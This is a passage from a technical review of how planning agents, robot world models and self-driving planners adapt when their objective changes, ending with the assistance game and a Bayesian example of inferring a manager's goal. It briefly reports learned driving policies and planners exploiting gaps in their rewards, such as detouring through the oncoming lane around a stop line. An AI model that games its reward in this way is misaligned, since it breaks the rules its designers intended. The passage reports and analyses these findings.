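The design follows experiments on animals and people. Its second phase resembles the stage of outcome devaluation in which a rat learns to dislike the pellets without access to the lever. By the end of that phase, an agent that plans well with an accurate model should be ready to head for T2. An agent that relies on stored action values has to revisit the rest of the environment to relearn them.

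To measure this, van Seijen and colleagues paused the third phase at regular intervals and ran test episodes from the middle of the environment. The agent's regret is

(1 − f₁)Δ + (1 − f₂)Δ + (1 − f₃)Δ + …

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the fractions of episodes that reached T2 in each test, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that fails every test for 2,000 steps and passes every test after that has a regret of 2,000.

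In a small grid, a planner that learned a one-step model and fully recomputed its values had a regret of 0. Q-learning had a regret of 39,520. Van Seijen and colleagues then compared models that predict different numbers of steps at once, all with a weaker planner that updated only the value of the current state:

| Model predicts | Regret with no earlier training | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
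| One step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The five-step model learned the task fastest from scratch, but it gained nothing from the earlier phases and adapted worst of the agents. A developer who compared the agents only by how fast they learned a single task would have chosen it.

They also tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, a model-free method, with a regret of 2,240 at its best setting compared with Sarsa's 7,300. But it still needed new experience that a good planner would not have needed, and doubling the number of simulations per move made little difference. PlaNet, another agent that plans with a learned model, never learned the original task, so they could not test how it adapted.

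*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the scoring. An agent passes if its average return is close to the best possible in both of the first two phases, with test episodes starting from anywhere. The third phase is optional, but it can show whether a failing agent can learn the new task at all.

Three planners that store their models and values in tables learned the original task about equally fast, but only one passed. It had a one-step model and kept updating the values of randomly chosen states, so the effect of the lower reward spread to the values of all states. The second had the same kind of model but updated only the state it was in, which left the values outside the zone out of date. The third, which had a two-step model, also failed. In the tests, both failing planners mostly moved back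 and forth and received no reward, as the corridor robot did between c1 and c2. Sarsa did better than either because it kept going to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

Wan and colleagues think outdated values also partly explain MuZero's result, because MuZero computes new targets for its value function only from states it visits.

### Learning a new reward without forgetting the others

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which uses its learned model to train a policy instead of searching before each action. The agents had to use camera images to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted in the second phase.

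Both agents failed because of how they learned the rewards. They train their models on a store of past experience called a replay buffer. If the buffer keeps everything, thousands of old experiences in which T1 gave a reward of 4 mix with new ones in which it gave 1, and the predicted reward stays too high. If the developer clears the buffer when the reward changes, the model learns the correct reward for T1 but soon forgets the rest of the environment, including the reward at T2. Neural networks often forget in this way when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

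Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) later repaired these agents in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* by changing which experiences the buffer discards. When a new experience arrives and the buffer already holds enough from the same neighbourhood, it drops the oldest one from that neighbourhood instead of the oldest overall. New experiences of T1 therefore replace old experiences of T1, while those of T2 stay. A network that learns which states are one action apart determines what counts as a neighbourhood.

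With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both passed. So did a neural-network version of Dyna, an older method that learns values from its model's predictions. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 with an ordinary large buffer and about 1 with the new buffer. The Dyna agent passed on Mountain Car with about 30,000 stored experiences, whereas the best ordinary buffer failed with 4.5 million.

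*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) instead divided the environment between several models. When a reward looks anomalous, the agent works out which part of the environment it came from, clears the old data for that part and retrains only the model for that part. With this method, agents of the same three types adapted, though the Dreamer agent used a newer version. The method groups states by the rewards they gave before the change, which suits a reduced reward at T1 but might work less well when the new objective distinguishes two places that used to give the same reward.

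The original failures are therefore no longer good evidence that agents with learned models cannot adapt. The repairs have limits, however. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues studied only reward changes in environments that were easy to explore, and reaching a target with the arm took only about 25 actions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes the LoCA test as narrow, but still concludes from it that, in general, having a model and searching with it does not ensure that an agent can revise what is outdated and keep what is still valid.

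LoCA is harder in one respect than planning for a user who announces the change, because its agents have to discover the new reward themselves. A planner that receives the new reward function avoids the problem of mixed memories, but it can still go wrong if its values are outdated or its model predicts outcomes under the old policy.

### A horizon that is too short

A planner can avoid outdated values by counting only the rewards it would receive within its search. Suppose the corridor robot does this, looking three moves ahead. From c3, c4 and c5 it can reach R within three moves, so it goes there. From c1 and c2 it can't, so it goes to L instead, for a reward of 1. Its average return is 1.464, compared with the best possible 1.64. This is much better than searching one move ahead with the old values, but the robot now ignores anything more than three moves away.

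Planners given a picture of the goal usually score a path by how close it comes to that goal. This would solve the corridor problem, where every step to the right brings the robot closer to R. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested how well this scoring works on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*.

In the first test, the planner had to tell an expert's next five steps from 100 random alternatives, starting from moments in successful demonstrations. It predicted where each sequence would lead and compared the predictions with an image from later in the demonstration. Its ranking counted as reliable if, on average, at least 90% of the random sequences scored worse than the expert's. The ranking was reliable only for targets up to five to ten steps ahead, depending on the network that encoded the images, while the full tasks took an expert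 16 to 53 steps.

A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but did not extend this range. Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and measured the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets. The planner, still looking only five steps ahead, succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so almost all of its failures at that distance came from the way it scored unfinished paths.

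The main problem seems to have been that when the target is far away, all the five-step paths end at similar distances from it, so the planner can hardly tell them apart. Distance can also mislead a planner that has to take a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it. This seems to have been a smaller problem, because the distance to the target fell almost steadily along the expert's paths.

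Looking further ahead helped. With a picture of the finished task as the goal, the learned model's success rates were:

| | Five steps ahead | Thirty steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Planning from the first image only | 23% | 36% |
| Observing and replanning after each step | 30% | 52% |

The thirty-step predictions needed six times as much computation. When Alrasheed and colleagues tried fewer sequences to keep the computation equal, the replanning robot still succeeded 47% of the time.

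Nearby subgoals helped more. The five-step planner succeeded 76% of the time when its target picture was continually updated to stay five steps ahead. But these pictures came from an expert doing the same task from the same starting position, and a user with a new objective would rarely have them. The subgoals would then have to come from another source, such as the vision-language model in World Action Planner, which divides the work into simple movements.

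A better score for unfinished paths would measure progress, for example by estimating how many steps remain. Such a score is in effect a value function, so it too becomes outdated when the goal changes unless it is general enough to cover the new one.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

A planner may also fail because it never considers a good sequence of actions. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) gave planners an exact simulator and the correct reward function, which removed every source of failure described so far except the limited horizon. The planners tried 2,000 random sequences of 30 actions. A four-legged body with eight joints reached about half the best known score for walking forwards. A humanoid robot with 20 joints scored 13 out of about 480. With so many joints, random movements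 almost never produce a step, and the robot falls.

When a policy trained to copy a successful agent proposed the movements, the humanoid's score for walking forwards rose to between 112 and 338, depending on the planner and model. The best combination scored 473 out of about 570 for walking backwards. The policy alone scored 277 forwards and 318 backwards, so planning did not always improve on it.

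Proposals from an unsuitable old task can hinder learning on a new one. When Byravan and colleagues began training robots to move into thousands of different poses, they used proposals from a policy that had learned the easier task of walking forwards. The robots learned more slowly and ended up performing worse than without the proposals. Transferring the dynamics model between tasks brought little benefit, although the body and its physics had not changed. The researchers suspect that a good model is of little use when the planner has no good actions to evaluate.

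Vision-language-action models can propose action sequences that already take the instruction into account. Alrasheed and colleagues had a version of π0 suggest eight sequences at every step. Their world model predicted the outcome of each, and the robot began the sequence whose predicted outcome was closest to a nearby subgoal. Over the 16 main tasks, success rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%, and it did not fall on any task. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, the learned world model achieved 82% of the gain that a perfect simulator would have given.

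Using the model raised success from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks. It didn't help on tasks with new objects or new kinds of motion, where success stayed near zero because none of the eight proposals was any good. DreamSteer had the same limitation.

### Model errors and plans that exploit them

Errors in a model matter more to a planner than their average size suggests, because the planner picks the sequence with the highest score. Suppose every sequence is really worth 0, but each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 scores will be about 2.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 will be about 3.9. The robot gets 0 in both cases, so the extra search has only found a larger error.

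A new objective makes prediction errors more likely because it leads the agent into situations that were rare in the model's training data. Small errors also accumulate when the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. INTACT, a system that proposes actions directly and can then refine them by search, succeeded in 85% of episodes on an arm-reaching task with its full search, and in all of them with 3.3% of that search. The paper does not attribute the difference to model errors, and it may also reflect how good INTACT's first proposals were. Results differed for other planners, such as LeWM, for which the paper's method for finding a sufficient amount of search settled on 80% of the original amount on the same task. The right amount of search evidently depends on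 the system, and adding more does not reliably fix the problem.

### Correcting the model during use

A planner gets a free check on its model after every action, because it can compare the predicted result with the observed one. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, use this comparison to correct the model while the robot works. As before, z is an encoded image and ẑ is the model's prediction of it. After each short burst of movement, the program makes one small adjustment to a few layers of the networks, in the direction that reduces

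Error = average of ‖ẑ − z‖² over the five most recent transitions

The robot then plans again with the adjusted model. The adjustment requires no rewards or demonstrations and adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

In one test, the robot trained on pushing four shapes into position, and the corrections nearly doubled its success rate on three unfamiliar shapes. In unfamiliar mazes, success rose from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when the program adjusted an earlier layer. The corrections can also partly make up for scarce training data. After training on 1,000 recordings of a single shape, the adapting model succeeded 60.8% of the time on that shape, compared with 43.5% for an unadapted model trained on 16 times as many recordings.

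However, this method learns only from the actions the planner chooses. Suppose the corridor robot's model wrongly predicts that moving right from c3 leaves it in c3, as if a door were locked. With the reward in L cut to 1, the robot at c3 should go to R for a return of 1.62. Instead it goes left to L for 0.81. Every prediction along the way is correct, so the robot never corrects its wrong prediction about moving right.

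Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this by making the model optimistic. They adjust it to reduce

Prediction error + α × average predicted cost of the plans it considered

The cost is the predicted distance from the goal, and α sets how optimistic the model is. The second term shifts the model towards predicting that its plans will work. In the corridor, this could lead the robot to try moving right from c3. If the door really were locked, the failed attempt would increase the prediction error, which would correct the model again.

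Across eight groups of tests with altered images, objects or physics, the optimistic method raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over an unadapted model, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's method. In two tests, Mete and colleagues made the model pessimistic by reversing the sign of the second term, and it did worse than with AdaJEPA's method. In a two-room navigation task with altered images, the optimistic method and AdaJEPA's both lowered the success rate, from 61.0% to about 57%.

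The optimistic term uses the current goal, so the adjusted model now depends on the objective. Mete and colleagues restore the original model after each task. Otherwise, optimism about one goal could distort the predictions for the next.

These experiments changed the robot's surroundings or gave it unfamiliar inputs, and so did related work on agents that keep learning after deployment. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a small real car adapted to altered dynamics in about 10,000 steps, but leaves reward changes to future work. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) discards old data when its prediction error rises. This method would not detect a change of objective, because a new objective does not make predictions of the next state less accurate. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for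 Resilient Space Robots* (2026) updates the dynamics but freezes the part that predicts rewards. This makes sense for a damaged robot with the same job, but if the job had also changed, the robot would adapt its movements to the old job.

### Objectives that the planner cannot express

Even perfect predictions don't help if they leave out something the new objective depends on, like the time of day in the rule about c4. Models trained for one objective are especially likely to have such gaps. Van Seijen and colleagues explain that some agents train their models to predict future observations accurately, while MuZero trains its model only to be useful for the task. If a robot has never lost reward by spilling coffee, the second kind of training does nothing to make its model distinguish a full cup from an empty one. The robot will need that distinction if a user later asks it not to spill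 anything.

Even a model trained to predict images may not represent the right distinctions. In some *AdaJEPA* tests, a robot that had learned to push a grey block was given a red one, or a red marker in place of the usual green one. Correcting the model helped only modestly, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on colour to tell the block from the marker. When they turned the model's predictions back into pictures, a red block could come out grey. This does not prove that the model had lost the colour, because the network that produced the pictures had trained only on grey blocks. Optimistic adaptation raised success on recoloured objects by 17.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the original method, so the model must have kept much of what the task required.

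The scorer can also cause the planner to fail. A picture of a cup on a shelf specifies where the cup should end up, but not that the robot should carry it level or avoid passing it over a laptop. Even if the model accurately predicts the cup's tilt and path, a planner that compares only the final predicted image with the picture will ignore them. A written instruction can include these conditions, but they affect the plan only if the scorer can recognise a tilted cup and checks the whole movement.

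## Self-driving cars: destination, driving style and fixed limits

A self-driving car's objective comes partly from the passenger and partly from traffic law and safety requirements. The passenger chooses a destination for each trip and may change it on the way. They may also prefer a driving style, such as gentle or fast. Law and safety add limits that no passenger should be able to change, such as stopping at red lights.

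Much driving software divides its work in a similar way. A route search finds a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination. Dijkstra's algorithm, a common method, works outwards from the car, always extending the shortest route it has found so far. A trajectory planner then decides where the car should be at each moment of the next few seconds, and a controller adjusts the steering and speed to keep the car close to that trajectory.

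A new destination requires another search of the same map, while a new driving style changes how the trajectory planner scores its options. The controller can stay the same in both cases because it only follows the trajectory it receives. To enforce the fixed limits, the route search leaves out lanes the car may not use, and the trajectory planner rejects manoeuvres that would break a rule.

Driving researchers use "planner" for almost any program that outputs a trajectory. Many of their "learned planners" turn observations directly into a trajectory without comparing predicted outcomes, so they are policies.

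### Overtaking or following

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and its trajectory planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest

Cost = seconds + a × discomfort + 3 × risk

The passenger controls a, the weight on discomfort, and the manufacturer fixes the weight on risk at 3. The planner predicts the time to the next junction, the discomfort and the risk for two manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Seconds | Discomfort | Risk | Cost with a = 1 | Cost with a = 3 |
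|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 40 | 6 | 2 | 52 | 64 |
| Follow | 52 | 1 | 1 | 56 | 58 |

The car overtakes at a = 1 and follows at a = 3. The choice switches at a = 1.8, where both manoeuvres have a cost of 56.8. If the passenger changes a, the new value takes effect the next time the planner compares its options.

Suppose the car could pass sooner by crossing a solid line. This manoeuvre would take 30 seconds, with a discomfort of 2 and a risk of 1. Its cost would be 35 with a = 1 and 39 with a = 3, lower than that of either legal manoeuvre. The planner therefore has to discard the illegal manoeuvre before comparing costs.

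A penalty would be less reliable, as with the wet floor in the corridor. Adding 20 for crossing the line is just enough to give a legal manoeuvre the lowest total at both settings. But if the manufacturer later lets passengers double the weight on time, crossing the line has a lower total than legal overtaking when a = 1 (85 compared with 92).

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, built a system much like this one, which chooses between trajectories from a rule-based planner and a learned one. A verifier first discards any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep the same speed and direction. If neither trajectory passes, the car brakes hard in a straight line. Otherwise it takes the trajectory with the higher score, which depends on

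Performance = (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 14

where each quantity lies between 0 and 1. An engineer could make the ride gentler by raising the 2, without retraining the learned planner, although the published tests kept the weights fixed.

The system multiplies performance by several other factors, including one for staying on the drivable area. A factor of 0 rules a trajectory out whatever its performance, as happens when the verifier predicts a collision. Smaller violations only lower the score. The drivable-area factor is the fraction of the trajectory inside that area, so a trajectory that is outside it 5% of the time and has a performance of 0.9 can score 0.855 and beat a fully legal one that scores 0.8.

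### Rule-based and learned planners on nuPlan

Many comparisons of these designs use nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The program under test drives one car in 15-second scenarios. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements ("non-reactive") or respond to the car according to a simple formula ("reactive"). The score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and compliance with the speed limit, multiplied by penalties for failures such as causing a collision or leaving the road.

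Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan to test the common assumption that rule-based planners cope badly with varied traffic. One of their rule-based planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old. It sets the car's acceleration to

A × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

where A is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* is the safety margin. Suppose A is 1 metre per second squared, the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15, and the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away. With a safety margin of 10 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. For a nervous passenger, an engineer could raise the margin to 15 metres, which lowers the acceleration to 0.24.

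This formula scored 76 with non-reactive traffic and 77 with reactive traffic, slightly more than PlanCNN, the best of the learned planners. Dauner and colleagues then extended it into PDM-Closed, which scored 93 and 92. PDM-Closed searches the map for a route and proposes 15 trajectories, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each trajectory for four seconds and picks the one with the highest score. The target speeds range from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, so no choice of scoring weights could make the planner aim to exceed it.

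Learned planners have improved a great deal since then. Diffusion Planner, from Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, learns from recorded driving, as does FlowDrive, whose extended version supplies Mosaic's learned trajectories. The GigaFlow policy, from Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, learned entirely in simulation. These are their scores on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios:

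| System | Type | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| GigaFlow | Learned | – | 93.8 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Mixed | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Mosaic | Mixed | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Mosaic also caused fewer collisions (16) than either of its two planners alone (25 each). The 2023 result therefore no longer reflects how well learned driving performs, though the best scores come from systems that combine learning with explicit rules.

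Some features of the test favour rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that the reactive traffic follows much the same formula as the Intelligent Driver Model, which may give planners based on that formula an unfair advantage. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with more realistic learned drivers, the scores of rule-based planners fell and those of learned ones rose. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) found that some of the test's measures instead favour imitation, because they reward staying close to what the human driver did and so penalise planners that drive well in a different way.

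PDM-Closed also scores its proposals with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. This gives it an edge on nuPlan that doesn't reflect general driving ability, but also shows an advantage of planning. The designers could give PDM-Closed the test's objective directly, whereas an imitator had to learn from people who weren't trying to maximize a nuPlan score.

nuPlan's scoring rule never changes, so none of these scores measures how well a system would follow a new objective. It is also a weak test of the fixed limits. Speeding only lowers one part of the average, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light does not affect the score at all.

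### Steering a diffusion planner

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until something resembling its training data remains. In Diffusion Planner, the result is a trajectory for the car, along with predictions for nearby vehicles. To change the style, an engineer writes an energy function E, which is higher for less desirable trajectories. At each step, the program shifts the trajectory towards lower energy. The aim is to draw a trajectory x with a probability proportional to

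q(x) × exp(−E(x))

where q(x) is its probability under the original model.

Suppose the original model chooses a quick trajectory 80% of the time and a gentle one 20% of the time. If guidance gives the quick one an energy of 2 and the gentle one 0, the car should choose the gentle one about 65% of the time. But if the gentle trajectory had an original probability of only 0.1%, the same guidance would raise it to just 0.7%. Giving the quick trajectory a much higher energy could overcome this, but the network would have to produce a kind of driving it had few examples of.

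Zheng and colleagues guided the trained model towards a target speed, a comfortable ride, a safe distance from other vehicles and staying on the road. In one test, they hid the speed limits from the model and set targets between 10 and 14 metres per second. The car's speed closely matched the targets without retraining. These results are individual examples, not a large test of how reliably the guidance works.

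In one example, Zheng and colleagues guided the car only to avoid collisions, and it drove off the road to escape a vehicle approaching from behind. When they added guidance for staying on the road, it avoided the vehicle without leaving the road. Guidance makes undesirable trajectories less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a manufacturer would still need a separate check for the fixed limits.

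### Driving styles learned through self-play

GigaFlow trains a policy that takes its reward weights as inputs. Its simulator fills city streets with up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. At the start of each episode, each one gets a vehicle size, a destination and its own random reward weights. The rewards cover reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and in lane, stopping at red lights and driving smoothly. Each road user receives only its own weights, so the policy also has to cope with aggressive traffic. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

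After training, a user can change the driving style by entering different weights. The destination is also an input, but the policy does not have to work out the whole route from the map. The program calculates distances between places beforehand with Dijkstra's algorithm, then gives the policy the distance to its next goal from points along nearby lanes.

The policy can still make decisions well in advance without searching. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead, it took another route. With its weights set for safety, it drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Both results are from simulation.

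GigaFlow treats traffic law as a preference with an adjustable weight, so lowering the weight on red lights makes the policy more likely to run them. Discounting causes a related problem because a long wait reduces the value of the reward for arriving, so running a light can yield a higher return even when the penalty is large. GigaFlow therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. In tests, the policy generally waited at longer lights too, but it learned to do so from a carefully chosen range of training lights rather than from a rule against crossing.

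Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and checked whether the weights changed the driving. Drivers with a low weight on collisions crashed more. Pairs of drivers whose collision weights were both below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Raising the weight on leaving the road made a difference only up to about 0.25. An input with a clear name can therefore have no effect over much of its range, and someone has to test the policy to find out where.

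They then tested the policies with every reward weight at its highest training value. Of the 110 red-light violations they examined, about 84% happened because the test used a different criterion for crossings than the training simulator. In the other 16%, the policy drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The simulator penalised only crossing the line, which spanned just the lane entering the junction, so a larger weight would not have helped.

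*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes this approach as highly effective, but notes that it needs a great deal of training and that designers still have to choose the range of weights. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights in training, but fixes them to a single "careful-driver" setting when the car is in use. This prevents passengers from weakening the safety rules, but also from choosing a driving style.

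### From camera images to a trajectory

End-to-end systems learn to turn camera images into a trajectory. UniAD, a well-known example, has learned modules for detecting vehicles, mapping the road and predicting movements, and a learned planner that uses their results. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced only the learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Because the textbook planners received UniAD's imperfect perception and no detailed map, the comparison isolates the choice of planner much better than nuPlan does.

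The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, which creates realistic camera images from recorded drives. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner and seven scored lower. The best textbook planner searches for a path that the car can physically drive, then optimises the steering and speed along it. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The best textbook planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner did so in 31, but it had no advantage when other cars steered towards it.

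Researchers have also added style controls to end-to-end systems. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, represent each style as a learned list of numbers that can be scaled or combined with others without retraining. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) instead retrains the last part of the network to match a particular driver, so a new style requires more training. According to *PLAN-S* (2026), most such systems apply the style only when choosing the final trajectory, which makes it hard to inspect how the style affects their earlier processing of the scene.

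*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) goes further by letting the passenger's intentions affect both the route and the reward. The system scored 93.0 on nuPlan with non-reactive traffic and 84.1 with reactive traffic. nuPlan has no passengers, so the researchers wrote a passenger description for each scenario. The nuPlan scores show only that the system still drove competently, but in separate tests, its trajectories changed in the intended direction.

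### What written costs leave out

The main argument for end-to-end driving is that hand-written objectives miss much of what makes driving good. At a stop line in Tartu, for example, a car should give way to traffic on the main road but otherwise need not stop. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way, so they could not reward their policy for doing so. In 63 scenarios where two cars would have collided if neither slowed down, the policy avoided every collision. But in 59% of the scenarios, the car on the main road gave way to the one at the stop line. Hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one scenario.

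Recordings of people contain many examples of giving way, even if nobody can write a formula for it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) therefore add a small amount of human driving to self-play. Written rules can also be too specific to the place they were designed for. On 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle that drives cautiously and uses bicycle lanes, Zheng and colleagues' Diffusion Planner scored 92 and the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 81. Zheng and colleagues attribute PDM-Closed's drop partly to features designed for nuPlan.

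Defenders of written cost functions reply that engineers can read them, change them and check the result. When Mosaic rejects a trajectory, an engineer can see which planner proposed it and why it failed. If a regulator bans a manoeuvre, the manufacturer can add a test for it without collecting new recordings or wondering whether the network has learned the rule.

However, an engineer who can read a cost function may still not foresee its effects. Look tuned the planners' weights on recorded drives and used them unchanged in HUGSIM, where one method barely accelerated and completed little of its route. On nuPlan, some textbook planners cut corners through the oncoming lane, a shortcut much like the one the self-play policy found at red lights.

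The two approaches can be combined, as in Mosaic, with a learned system proposing natural-looking trajectories and a written check rejecting illegal ones. This works well for rules that a program can test, such as a ban on crossing a solid line. It does not help with giving way at a stop line until someone can define "giving way" precisely enough for a program to check.

### What passengers can change

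Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to its *Announcements*, passengers can change the destination, add up to four stops, ask the car to pull over, or tell it to move ahead if the drop-off point is unsuitable. They can also adjust the temperature, music and spoken announcements, but the list includes no setting for driving style. Waymo says elsewhere that the car plans its route before the trip and changes it when necessary, for example after missing a turn.

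These controls can be inadequate in an emergency. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that passengers can change the destination at any time or call for help, but cannot take control of the car. A human driver might break a traffic rule to escape an attacker, but a fixed limit that prevents passengers from causing accidents also prevents them from making the car do this.

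Tesla's driver-assistance system requires a person to supervise it at all times. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual, lists five speed profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The driver can switch between them while driving by turning a scroll wheel, and the faster profiles also change lanes more often. Drivers can separately choose a destination, whether to use carpool lanes, and whether to park or stop at the kerb on arrival. The manual does not explain how the software produces each profile's effects, so the profiles are not evidence for either planners or policies.

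Tesla's profiles partly mix driving style with obedience to the law. The manual describes only Sloth as keeping to the speed limit, and under all five profiles the system considers the limit along with other factors, such as the speed of surrounding traffic. InsideEVs reported that two of the three profiles in an earlier version, Average and Assertive, let the car roll through stop signs illegally. The available profiles also vary by country. The system offered every profile except Mad Max when The Driven tested it in Australia in June 2026.

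In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked Tesla for information about Mad Max, a more aggressive driving setting. Drivers had said on social media that cars using it could exceed posted speed limits (Claims Journal, 2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened a broader investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. The agency said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. A driverless taxi has no such person, so its operator has to build these legal limits into the car.

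## Agents that must find out what the user now wants

A passenger can enter a new destination, and a manager can type in a new reward for room L, but users often don't state a new objective this explicitly. They may only take over the controls for a moment, or say something that conflicts with an earlier request. The agent then has to work out what they want before it can adapt.

### The assistance game

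The standard model of this problem is the assistance game, which Russell recommends for tasks without a known objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching what the person does.

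These probabilities are the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of strategies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its belief, and the person's choices depend only on those and θ. The robot therefore doesn't need to remember every past action. The person can calculate the belief too, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, and can choose actions that correct it.

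Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person first makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this might conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that both matter about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. A robot that assumes people always work as efficiently as possible would miss such signals.

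### One correction, step by step

Suppose the corridor robot is at c3 with a parcel for one of the two rooms. Delivering to the room the manager wants earns a reward of 4, and delivering to the other earns nothing. The robot assigns probability 0.8 to the manager wanting L, so it is about to go left when the manager pushes it to the right.

The push could be a mistake. A common assumption is that people usually choose the better action but make more mistakes when the difference is small:

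P(push right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_right − Q_left)/β))

Q_right and Q_left are the values of the two moves, given what the manager wants. A larger β means the manager makes more mistakes. If the manager wants R, moving right from c3 is worth 3.24 and moving left is worth 2.624, so with β = 0.28 the manager pushes right with probability 0.9. If the manager wants L, the two values swap and the probability of pushing right is 0.1.

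Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that the manager wants R:

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26 = 0.69

The robot should now go right because its belief about the manager's reward has changed. Its model of the corridor and its aim of earning that reward are still the same.

### A change of mind that looks like a mistake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, so a robot that follows their definition treats every push as evidence about one fixed goal. Suppose it starts with even odds between the rooms, and the manager pushes it left from c3 ten times during the morning. Each push multiplies the odds for L by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so by noon they are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one.

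After lunch the manager wants R and pushes the robot right. The push lowers the odds against R only to 387 million to one, so the robot concludes that the manager's hand slipped. R becomes the more likely goal only after eleven pushes to the right.

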